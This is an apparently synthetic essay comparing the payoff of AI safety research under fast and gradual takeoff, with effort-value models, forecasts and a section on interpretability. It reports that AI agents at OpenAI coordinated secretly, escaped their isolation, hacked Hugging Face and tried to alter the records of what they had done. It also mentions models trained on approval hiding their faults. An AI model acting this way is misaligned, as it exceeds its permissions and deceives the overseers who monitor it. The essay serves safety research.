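# Which AI safety research pays off whether takeoff is fast or gradual?

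## What changes for safety research if takeoff is fast rather than gradual?

AI takeoff is the period between AI of roughly human ability and AI that far exceeds people in almost every field. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a gradual one lasts years or decades. Researchers disagree about which to expect. The speed matters for AI safety research, the technical work of keeping AI systems from causing a catastrophe, because research takes time to do and then to put to use. A project that would help a lot during a ten-year takeoff may come to nothing in a ten-week one. Planning for ten weeks also has a risk, because if takeoff lasts ten years, the project may duplicate work that thousands of people would have done anyway.

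### Speed, jumps and dates

People often confuse the speed of takeoff with capability jumps and timelines. A capability jump is a large gain in ability between one AI system and the next, with no intermediate system to learn from. Timelines are estimates of when takeoff begins, not how long it lasts. People who expect takeoff soon often also expect it to be fast and to involve capability jumps, but none of these implies the others.

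Whether takeoff begins early or late, it can be fast without a sudden jump in capability, or gradual with one. Suppose AI matches people in 2028, and over the next four months one company builds forty versions, each slightly better than the last, ending far above any human. This takeoff is fast but has no jump. Researchers could in principle examine every version, though they would have about three days for each. Now suppose AI matches people in 2028, stalls for six years, and then a single new system far surpasses everyone in 2034. This takeoff is gradual but ends in an enormous jump, so researchers may learn little about the new system from six years of studying the old one.

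### What speed changes for researchers

The most familiar difference is how much warning people get. In a gradual takeoff, people have years to learn from the harm done by AI systems that are too weak to do irreversible harm. In a fast takeoff, the danger may never become much more obvious than it was the month before takeoff began.

A gradual takeoff is less reassuring than it sounds, because companies fix the faults their customers complain about but have much less reason to fix faults nobody can see. Training a model on human approval can also reward it for hiding a fault as readily as for not having one. Years of gradual progress could therefore produce well-behaved products and a public that dismisses safety worries as alarmism. However, many people did work out, just from using social media, that their feeds were designed to get clicks at their expense. How much warning a gradual takeoff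 gives probably depends on whether anybody looks for the hidden faults.

Some warning has already come, whether takeoff turns out to be fast or gradual. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work on tests of hacking ability, each supposedly isolated from the others. Agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models) and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. If a fast takeoff began next month, there would not be time for a second and third warning, or for anyone to act on them.

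Takeoff speed also changes how many other people work on the problem. In a 2022 essay, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that if takeoff is fast, the people who already worry about AI catastrophe should assume that they will cause most of the relevant research. Like researchers in an ordinary field, they would try to solve the technical problems themselves. If takeoff is gradual, he argued, many of the same problems appear first in commercial systems that don't threaten anyone's survival, and industry puts a lot of work into them. The early researchers are then in effect collaborating with a much larger group who will come later and may be less careful, so their job is to look ahead and find what that group will miss.

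This changes which projects look like good choices. Shlegeris's example was methods in which AI systems help people judge the output of other AI systems, for instance by arguing opposite sides of a question. He had come to think that companies would adopt the simple versions without prompting, because using existing models to check new ones is an obvious idea. Early researchers could still add an account of where these methods stop working. Choosing a project under gradual takeoff therefore requires guessing which ideas will be obvious, to whom, and when.

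Critics raised two doubts that still seem sound. Industry might do a lot of work that yields no general lessons, such as making a self-driving car behave by adding a separate patch for each situation. And by some definitions of alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), people who weren't particularly worried about extinction were already doing most of it in 2022.

A third complication is that Shlegeris used "slow takeoff" to mean a world in which AI is already a very big deal before it reaches human level, so his contrast is partly about the run-up to takeoff. That part of the question is largely settled, since AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. But a long, conspicuous run-up can still end in a takeoff of a few weeks. In that case, industry would have worked alongside the early researchers during the run-up but given them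 very little help at the end.

A fast takeoff also makes it harder to apply safety results from weaker models to stronger ones. Researchers experiment on models that could not overpower humanity, and the results are valuable to the extent that they apply to models that could. In a gradual takeoff, researchers can repeat an experiment on each new generation to check whether the result still holds. Human-level systems that stay around for several years would also make excellent test subjects. In a fast takeoff, the final systems may come from designs that other AI systems worked out a few weeks earlier, and nobody will have repeated the experiments on them.

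A large jump in capability does as much damage here as speed does, because it breaks the chain even in a slow takeoff. A long takeoff can also make today's work less useful. Over a decade, companies may abandon the present way of building models, and findings tied to it would become obsolete, whereas a fast takeoff that began next year would start from something like current systems. Some researchers hold that no takeoff is slow enough to close the gap, because there will always be a first system capable of winning a fight with humanity, and everything people know about it will come from systems that were not. Others reply that years of practice on nearly-as-capable systems make success on that first occasion much more likely. Both points can be right, and the main question is how well the practice transfers.

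A fast takeoff could still supply a lot of AI labour for safety research, but it would leave little time to use that labour and check the results. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems do AI research at expert level, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Even one million would supply 250,000 researcher-years over a three-month takeoff, and 1% of that would give safety 2,500. However, all of this work would have to fit into three months, even though some experiments can't start until others finish and people have to check the conclusions. The company would also have to commit that 1% in the middle of a race. In a gradual takeoff, human supervisors would have years to find out which of the AI researchers' results they can trust before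 relying on them.

Finally, a fast takeoff leaves less time for adoption. A safety method does nothing until the people who build dangerous systems use it, and ideas spread slowly because researchers have to refine the arguments, gather evidence, write textbooks and wait out the holdouts. Even a willing company faces physical delays. Large training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, so a method that has to go in at the start of training might get only one chance in a four-month takeoff. A method that works on a finished model could go in within days. Delays outside the company are worse. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, they point out, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one recipient at a time. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, so they have to be in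 place before a fast takeoff starts.

### Payoff, and two meanings of "robust"

A project's payoff is how much a unit of research effort on it reduces the chance of catastrophe in a given scenario, so each project has one payoff for fast takeoff and another for gradual takeoff. The numbers in this table are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| Project | Payoff if takeoff is fast | Payoff if takeoff is gradual |
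|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 9 |
| C | 5 | 6 |

A and B are scenario-specific projects, each with a high payoff at one takeoff speed and little at the other. C is a general project with a decent payoff at both.

C is robust in the weak sense that it has some value in each scenario, but so are A and B, so this barely helps in choosing among them. A project is robust in the strong sense if it does better than the alternatives in each scenario, which would make it an easy choice whatever one believes about takeoff speed. Nothing in the table meets that standard, because A beats C if takeoff is fast and B beats C if it is gradual. Showing that a project is robust in the weak sense doesn't show that it is robust in the strong sense.

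When no project is best at both speeds, one way to choose is by expected value, the average payoff with each scenario weighted by its probability. If the two speeds are equally likely, C has the highest expected value at 5.5, against 5 for B and 4.5 for A. If fast takeoff has only a 20% chance, B leads with 7.4 to C's 5.8. Another way is to minimise the worst regret, where regret is the gap in a given scenario between the chosen project's payoff and the best payoff available. C's regret is 3 at either speed, while A's reaches 8 and B's reaches 7, so this method favours C whatever the probabilities. Maximising expected value does require the probabilities, so the evidence on speed matters to anyone who chooses that way.

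### The evidence on speed in late 2026

Most of the current argument is about AI systems building AI systems. They do a growing share of this work, and if they come to do nearly all of it, each generation will enlarge the workforce that builds the next. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, call the possible result an intelligence explosion, meaning AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

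Writers use the terms in this debate inconsistently. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is a far stronger claim than fast takeoff. Some writers use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback at all and others use it to mean fully autonomous growth, as two of the paper's authors complain in a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The paper focuses instead on self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. This is the most discussed route to fast takeoff, but it is not the same thing, since an acceleration can start slowly or stop early.

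Whether the loop accelerates depends on whether growth in the AI workforce outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists measure this with *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds steady at exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If those values held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's rate within about a year and a half.

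A year and a half is longer than a fast takeoff, so even this curve begins gradually. The order of events matters a lot, because if AI automates AI research well before it matches people at everything else, the acceleration could be far along by the time takeoff begins.

Several obstacles could prevent a software-driven explosion. Finding better algorithms requires experiments, which require computing power. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data available indicate that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. They also list other possible obstacles, including shortages of data, tasks that resist automation, and long training runs.

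Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how close the loop is to sustaining itself. Their condition is that three quantities, multiplied together, exceed 1:

*return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1*

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last term at 6.5, based on the historical relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The middle term then has to exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

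The best available guess is that each additional point in a model's score makes engineers 9% faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold speed-up, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high. By this estimate, the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

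The paper describes this calculation as rough, and it is only weak evidence. The 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was rising. If research productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, the recent figure would be 19%. The threshold is also uncertain. The paper lists estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year, and using tenfold instead of threefold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. But research effort has probably been growing faster than threefold too, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which numbers matter, and several of them are held by companies that do not publish them.

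An acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model-building than others. If two necessary processes each use half the computing power and AI cuts one's use to zero, overall efficiency doubles, then stops improving until something speeds up the other. AI might also improve quickly at tasks with quick, checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, but stay mediocre at the rest, which would be dramatic without amounting to takeoff. Toby Ord takes a different approach in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and also reaches a cautious result. He finds that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to get than the economists' models imply, though some other kinds of growth still outpace any exponential. He also thinks modellers have neglected how long each cycle of the feedback loop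 takes, which is pivotal to the outcome.

The laboratories' own figures look like the start of a takeoff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts how the company's staff went from writing all their code by hand, to pasting in snippets from chatbots, to working with agents that write entire files. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development with people supervising it only at a high level, and by August that share had grown to 26%. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August, according to a company chart that the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) describes.

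These figures are self-reported, though, and they measure how much companies use AI, not how much it speeds up their research. A company can hand a quarter of its research to AI and barely speed up if the other three quarters limit its progress. In an outside test, METR gave six AI models a public contest in training a small language model as quickly as possible, starting from a record that people had already heavily optimised. With up to $10,000 to spend, the agents made only small contributions, The Decoder reported. That record was hard to improve on, and newer models may do better. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence is insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research, and that the public depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

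Forecasts have shifted towards more dramatic outcomes. In an August 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with a proven record at prediction) gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Paul Christiano's change of tone is perhaps more telling, since he has long been among the best-known believers in a gradual takeoff. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026)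 reports that he now sees "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. His statement is more about danger and dates than about the length of takeoff, and all of these are opinions about a process nobody has observed.

Fast and gradual takeoff both remain possible. The METR note lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out but finds overwhelming evidence for none of them. It does not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, though its rough calculation suggests the loop has so far been too weak to produce one.

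## How much is an hour of research today worth at each speed?

In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued that when nobody can rule out either speed, putting most of the effort into the likelier one can be a mistake, because the same hour of research achieves more at one speed than at the other.

### The argument for assuming a fast takeoff

In a gradual takeoff, public support for addressing AI risk is expected to grow until it at least matches support for addressing climate change. That could produce perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. Researchers would also know by then what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. An hour of work today adds very little to that total. In a fast takeoff, there is much less time for outside help to arrive, so the same hour is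 a much bigger share of all the work anyone will do. If each extra hour achieves less than the one before, today's hour is worth more in a fast takeoff.

They concluded that technical researchers can reasonably assume a fast takeoff, even if they hope for a gradual one, but that people choosing a strategy can't reasonably do so, because their decisions can change how likely a fast takeoff is.

The essay's example is AI that imitates the brain. Such a system would probably be harder to understand and control than one with a clear internal structure, but that may also make it worse at improving itself, and so less likely to cause a fast takeoff. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clear design leads to a fast takeoff half the time, with a 50% chance of catastrophe if takeoff is fast and 20% if it is gradual. Its overall risk is 35%. Suppose the brain-like design is more dangerous at both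 speeds, at 60% and 25%, but leads to a fast takeoff only a fifth of the time. Its overall risk is 32%, so it is the safer choice, though a strategist who assumed a fast takeoff would have rejected it.

Research and strategy are hard to separate in practice. A safety team that makes AI agents better at running experiments may help cause the fast takeoff it is preparing for. If the team takes fast takeoff as given, it will overlook that risk.

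### Cotton-Barratt's model

The essay did not calculate how much more the hour is worth. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, offered a way to do so, but for AI timelines rather than takeoff speeds. He compared AI that arrives within 20 years of 2015 with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. His model has no term for how long takeoff lasts.

It starts from ignorance about how hard the problem is. In an earlier essay, Cotton-Barratt imagined a problem that researchers solve once their total effort reaches some threshold, and not at all before then. Nobody knows the threshold, even to the nearest power of ten. It might be 300 researcher-years or 30,000. A simple way to express this is to say that the threshold lies somewhere between a low figure *x* and a high figure *y*, and that every doubling in between is equally likely to contain it. The chance that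 a total effort of *z* is enough is then

*chance of success = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *x* is 100 researcher-years and *y* is 100,000, the range covers about ten doublings, so each doubling of total effort adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Going from 200 to 400 researcher-years helps as much as going from 20,000 to 40,000, which costs a hundred times more. The gain from one extra unit of effort is

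*extra chance of success = 1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ x))*

so it is proportional to 1 divided by total effort. In this example, one more researcher-year adds about 0.014 percentage points if the total is 1,000, and a tenth of that if the total is 10,000.

The total here is all the work people will do before they need the answer, including work nobody has started. So an extra hour spent on a scenario that almost nobody studies today can still be worth little if many researchers will work on it later.

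Cotton-Barratt then adjusts for relevance. People who work on a technology long before it exists will get some of it wrong, so an hour now may be worth only a fraction of an hour spent when the technology is nearly ready. The payoff of today's hour is proportional to its relevance divided by total effort, and its expected value is that payoff times the probability of the scenario. Dividing the early scenario by the late one gives

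*value ratio = (probability if early ÷ probability if late) × (relevance if early ÷ relevance if late) × (total effort if late ÷ total effort if early)*

The effort term is inverted because more total effort makes each hour worth less. The term for the width of the range, ln(*y* ÷ *x*), cancels if people are equally uncertain about how hard the two problems are. Even if one problem's difficulty could span six powers of ten and the other's only three, leaving this term out would change the answer by only a factor of two.

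Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, for the inputs. The last row of the table comes from a second model.

| Input | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | eight estimates, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance, early ÷ late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total effort, late ÷ early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, late ÷ early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

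With the medians, an extra hour of research aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as one aimed at late AI (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3), even though early AI seemed only between a fifth and a quarter as likely.

This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted that, so he built a second model in which work attracts more work. If a field has done 100 researcher-years of work, adding one more raises the total by 1%, and the total stays 1% higher for as long as the field grows by a fixed percentage each year. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. The larger final total in the late scenario therefore no longer reduces the value of working on it. The amount of work already done on each problem matters instead, since one researcher-year is a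 bigger percentage of a smaller total. The value ratio becomes the probability ratio times the ratio of past work, or 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. By this calculation, an hour on the late scenario is worth about 1.5 times as much as an hour on the early one.

Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. In the first model, the ratio is 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every input and 153 with the highest. In the second, it ranges from 0.17 to 17. It would be odd for one person to hold all the extreme views, but disagreement about a single input can be enough to bring the ratio below 1. With everything else at the median, changing the effort ratio from 10 to 1.4 lowers the result from 3.3 to 0.46.

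These were guesses by a few colleagues at one institute, who discussed the probabilities before estimating them but not the other inputs. The true ratio could easily be far from 3.3 in either direction. Cotton-Barratt's main conclusion was that neither kind of work was likely to beat the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good project for the less favoured scenario can still beat an ordinary project for the other. The probability estimate is now the most outdated input. A ratio of 0.22 gives early AI about an 18% chance, if AI arrives in either period. Ord's median date for AI capable of taking over the world is now 2038, according to an August 2026 interview by the podcast host Robert Wiblin, so he must think arrival by 2035 is far more likely than that.

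### Applying the model to takeoff speed

The same formula can compare fast with gradual takeoff, but nobody has collected estimates for the new inputs it needs. Suppose fast takeoff has a 25% chance and gradual takeoff 75%, today's work is half as relevant to a fast takeoff as to a gradual one, and a gradual takeoff gets ten times as much total safety work as a fast one. An hour of research aimed at fast takeoff is then worth 1/3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.67 times as much as an hour aimed at gradual takeoff. The table shows how this ratio changes when one input changes at a time.

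| Probability, fast ÷ gradual | Relevance, fast ÷ gradual | Total effort, gradual ÷ fast | Value ratio, fast ÷ gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.67 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.5 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 10 | 5 |

The answer flips once the effort ratio falls below 6.

The relevance ratio could be above or below 1. In 2015 most of Cotton-Barratt's colleagues put it at 1 or higher, presumably because AI that arrives soon will resemble the AI people can already study. The ratio is harder to judge for takeoff speed, because today's findings could go out of date whether takeoff is fast or gradual. The 0.5 is a deliberately pessimistic estimate for fast takeoff.

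The effort ratio is harder to estimate, but it is probably lower than the "hundreds of times" in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay might suggest. Work people do before takeoff counts towards the total at both speeds, and AI systems will also do safety research during takeoff, even a short one. Suppose people do 10,000 researcher-years of work before takeoff, and then, as in the earlier example, there are a million AI researchers, with 1% of them working on safety. A three-month takeoff adds 2,500 researcher-years, and a ten-year takeoff adds 100,000 even if the AI workforce never grows. The totals are 12,500 and 110,000, which gives an effort ratio of 8.8. An hour of research today is still worth about 1.5 times as much in the fast takeoff.

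But suppose the company in the fast takeoff becomes alarmed and puts 10% of its AI researchers on safety, while the gradual takeoff stays at 1%. The fast total rises to 35,000, the effort ratio drops to 3.1, and an hour of research today is worth about twice as much in the gradual takeoff. If people could trust and use only a tenth of that hurried work, the ratio would return to 8.8. So the case for assuming a fast takeoff depends heavily on how much of the AI researchers' hurried work people could use.

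Uncertainty about total research effort strengthens the case for work aimed at a fast takeoff. In the model, the expected value of an extra hour depends on the average of 1 ÷ total effort, which differs from 1 ÷ the average total. If a fast takeoff is equally likely to allow 1,000 or 100,000 researcher-years, the average total is 50,500, but an extra hour is worth as much on average as it would be if the total were known to be about 2,000. This is because the hour is worth 100 times as much in the low case as in the high one. Someone who has no idea how much work a fast takeoff would allow should therefore use a figure near the low end.

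The second model, in which work attracts more work, favors gradual takeoff instead. If people have done equal amounts of work on each speed, the value ratio equals the probability ratio, so an hour of research on gradual takeoff is worth three times as much as an hour on fast takeoff. I don't think a funder should put much weight on this model here, because it assumes that a field's past work drives its growth, whereas in a gradual takeoff much of the growth would come from governments and companies reacting to AI itself.

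Even where the next hour of research is better spent on fast takeoff, each further hour is worth less as more people prepare for it. With the probability and relevance figures above, researchers should stop favouring fast takeoff once the total effort expected to go into it reaches a sixth of that expected for gradual takeoff.

People disagree about whether something like this has already happened with timelines. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that researchers neglected the possibility that AI would arrive early because nobody wants to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste of time. In March 2026 Ord argued in *Broad Timelines*, published by the research organisation Forethought, that the world at large still does too little to prepare for early AI, but that specialists may now do too much. He thinks they underrate projects that take five years or more. He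 estimates a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a five-year project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. That figure doesn't account for how neglected direct safety work is today.

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, replied that most people should still focus on early AI. He gives a 25% chance that AI fully automates AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five, and he thinks early scenarios are more dangerous, more neglected and easier to plan for. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, leans slightly the same way and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one gives AI a 30% chance of arriving. None of them counts how many people work on what, and Ord says the full portfolio is hard to know. The answer depends more on the effort ratio than on any other number, and nobody seems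 to have measured that ratio for timelines or for speed.

### If success does not follow the logarithm

All of this assumes that each doubling of effort produces the same gain. Cotton-Barratt warned in an appendix that the result depended quite a bit on this assumption, and small changes to it do reverse the answer.

Some jobs have no diminishing returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish, where each extra dollar removes about as much as the last. If safety research worked like that, total effort would drop out of the formula. The value ratio would be 1/3 × 0.5, or about 0.17, so an hour aimed at gradual takeoff would be worth about six times as much as one aimed at fast takeoff. In an intermediate case, where success rose with the square root of effort, the tenfold effort ratio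 would contribute a factor of only about 3.2. The value ratio would then be 0.53, and an hour aimed at gradual takeoff would still be worth nearly twice as much.

Safety research is mostly unlike hauling rubbish, and Cotton-Barratt later applied the same approach to whole research fields. But the assumption is weakest when total effort is small, as it is in a fast takeoff.

Suppose a task requires a minimum amount of work that no clever idea can avoid. Cotton-Barratt describes one with a part of unknown difficulty and a tedious part that is certain to take 1,000 units of effort. If a fast takeoff allows only 600 units, the task can't be finished and a 601st unit achieves nothing. If a gradual takeoff allows 6,000, an extra unit still helps. The gradual takeoff allows ten times as much effort, as before, but the ratio of an extra unit's value in the fast takeoff to its value in the gradual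 one is zero.

Even a modest suspicion that such a minimum exists matters. At the value ratio of 1.67, a 40% chance that fast takeoff falls short of the minimum makes an hour of research today worth the same at both speeds, and a higher chance makes it worth more under gradual takeoff. The minimum might also be one of calendar time, since a three-month training run can't fit into a ten-week takeoff, however much labour is added. Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered the benefits of doing work in sequence instead of all at once, but thought the quantity of extra work in a gradual takeoff would probably outweigh them. They added that a slower takeoff also lets people do more of the extra work in sequence.

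An hour of research today can also be worth a lot in a gradual takeoff if a solution is known but laborious. If people are sure that some brute-force method would work after 100,000 units of effort, and a gradual takeoff would get them to 99,000, the hours that supply the last 1,000 are worth a great deal.

How worrying this is depends on how little people know about the difficulty. A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's essay asked whether their argument holds if success follows an S-shaped curve, where early effort does little and effort in the middle does the most. The reply was that the S-shape is plausible if effort is on a logarithmic scale, but that even then an extra hour is probably worth more towards the left of the curve, where total effort is lower, than in the middle.

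Some arithmetic supports the reply if we know very little about how hard the problem is. Suppose beliefs about the difficulty follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. An extra hour is then worth most when total effort is only about 1/200 of the median difficulty, and is worth less as effort increases beyond that. Total effort in a fast takeoff would have to be very small to fall below that point. If the standard deviation is only a factor of two, the peak comes at about 60% of the median difficulty, and effort in a fast takeoff could easily fall below it. So anyone who is confident that the problem is hard, and roughly how hard, has a good reason not to assume a fast takeoff.

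However, work that falls short of a threshold may not be wasted. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand an unfinished research programme to AI systems, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgment about what to pursue. An hour of research today would then keep some of its value in a fast takeoff, provided the AI systems had time to finish the work.

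### What avoiding a takeover is worth

So far, preventing a catastrophe has counted equally in every scenario. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill dispute this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator takes over instead than if a good future follows. An hour that reduces the risk of AI takeover should therefore count for more in scenarios where the future is likely to go well if AI doesn't take over.

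*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each scenario, it estimates the chance of clearing each of four further hurdles once AI takeover has been avoided, then multiplies the four chances together. The result is on a scale, defined in the footnotes, where 0 is a future in which AI has taken over and 1 is the best achievable future.

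| Chance of success, given no AI takeover | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| People with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Those values survive reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
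| **Value of the future** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.044** | **0.068** |

MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor, but comparing dates requires only the ratios between each author's own estimates. The future is worth 1.29 times as much in the 2035 scenario as in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures, and 1.54 times as much on MacAskill's. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it in the 2027 scenario by about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. Both expect the value to fall again by 2045, mainly because they think China and other authoritarian states are likely to have more influence by then.

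These numbers are uncertain because most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the two rows about values, where the authors describe their figures as guesses or say they have little confidence in them. They also write that they could have put 2027 ahead if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their argument that the calculation should include the value of the future is more likely to hold up.

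The scenarios differ in date, so the factors do not transfer directly to takeoff speed. But Taylor and MacAskill expect a later takeoff to be slower, partly because whatever makes AI progress difficult would both delay the start and lengthen what follows. They also expect the quickest feedback loops, such as AI improving software, to be automated before slower ones, such as building chip factories. If gradual takeoff did carry the same advantage as the 2035 scenario, the illustrative ratio of 1.67 would drop to 1.29 on Taylor's figures and 1.08 on MacAskill's, leaving fast takeoff barely ahead. The true adjustment for speed might be larger, because Chinese influence lowers the value of the 2035 scenario and depends more on the date than on the length of takeoff.

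Taylor and MacAskill give researchers and funders different advice because what each can do depends on how much time they have. Experienced safety researchers can start work on the 2027 scenario immediately. There are few of them, they can't quickly train more, and little outside help will arrive by 2027. Taylor and MacAskill therefore find it plausible that these researchers can reduce risk so much more in that scenario that it makes up for the less valuable future. They advise these researchers to focus on the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range.

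Money is harder to use quickly. According to the note, probably nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027, since new organisations and new researchers take time to become productive. By 2035, funders would have more to spend it on. A slower takeoff might also include a long period when AI researchers are about as capable as humans and people can still control them, and funders could pay for as many copies as they could afford. The note therefore advises funders to aim closer to 2035.

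They add that resources can grow in the meantime, and cite past growth of 10–25% a year in the effective altruism movement, which funds a good deal of AI safety work. Over eight years, that would multiply a budget by between two and six. The advantage is smaller than this suggests, because under the logarithmic model a small funder's effect depends on its share of total spending. If everyone else's budget grows just as fast, that share stays the same and the funder gains nothing by waiting.

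Funders who wait also have to be able to spend quickly at the end. Cook and Corlouer's *The optimal timing of spending on AI safety work* (2022) allows for a "fire alarm", a warning shortly before human-level AI arrives, after which a philanthropist wants to spend whatever money is left. If takeoff then lasts ten weeks, funders won't have time to recruit and train people. They would have to spend the money on AI labour, and the companies that own it may not sell it.

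## Does interpretability stay useful at both speeds?

The calculations so far treat all safety research as a single project. Interpretability is one of the stronger candidates for research that is useful whether takeoff is fast or gradual. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn what the model represents and why it acts as it does. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers try to work out what these activations stand for.

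### The case for looking inside

People usually check an AI system by looking at its output, which gets harder as the system gets better. Engineers may not be able to tell whether a chip design far beyond their own ability contains a back door. If an interpretability tool could show that the model represented the design as sabotaged while producing it, the engineers wouldn't need to understand the design. A deceptive system can also write whatever its examiners want to read, but disguising its internal computations seems much harder. Once researchers have a tool that works, they may be able to apply it to the next model quickly.

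In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would bet strongly on getting there within 5–10 years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

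On those dates, if takeoff begins in 2027 and lasts ten weeks, the MRI arrives three to eight years too late. If takeoff lasts ten years, the MRI arrives with two to seven years left to use it. AI researchers could bring the date forward, but in the short takeoff they would have only ten weeks to do it. Amodei also argued that the race is not all-or-nothing, since each advance makes problems easier to diagnose. Interpretability's usefulness in a fast takeoff therefore depends mostly on how much today's imperfect tools could help.

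In a fast takeoff, interpretability tools would do some good if they work on new models, perhaps with new architectures, if researchers can rerun them within days, and if somebody acts on the results. If each condition has a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all three hold only about a third of the time. In a gradual takeoff, there is time to try again if a condition fails.

### Do the tools transfer to new models?

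Detailed knowledge of one model probably transfers worst to new models. According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, and even a small model may contain a billion. The company used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts. The summary *White-Box Interpretability* describes another sparse autoencoder, which the company trained on a snapshot of the later Claude Mythos Preview. The old catalogue of concepts is of little use for a new model unless researchers can match concepts between the two models.

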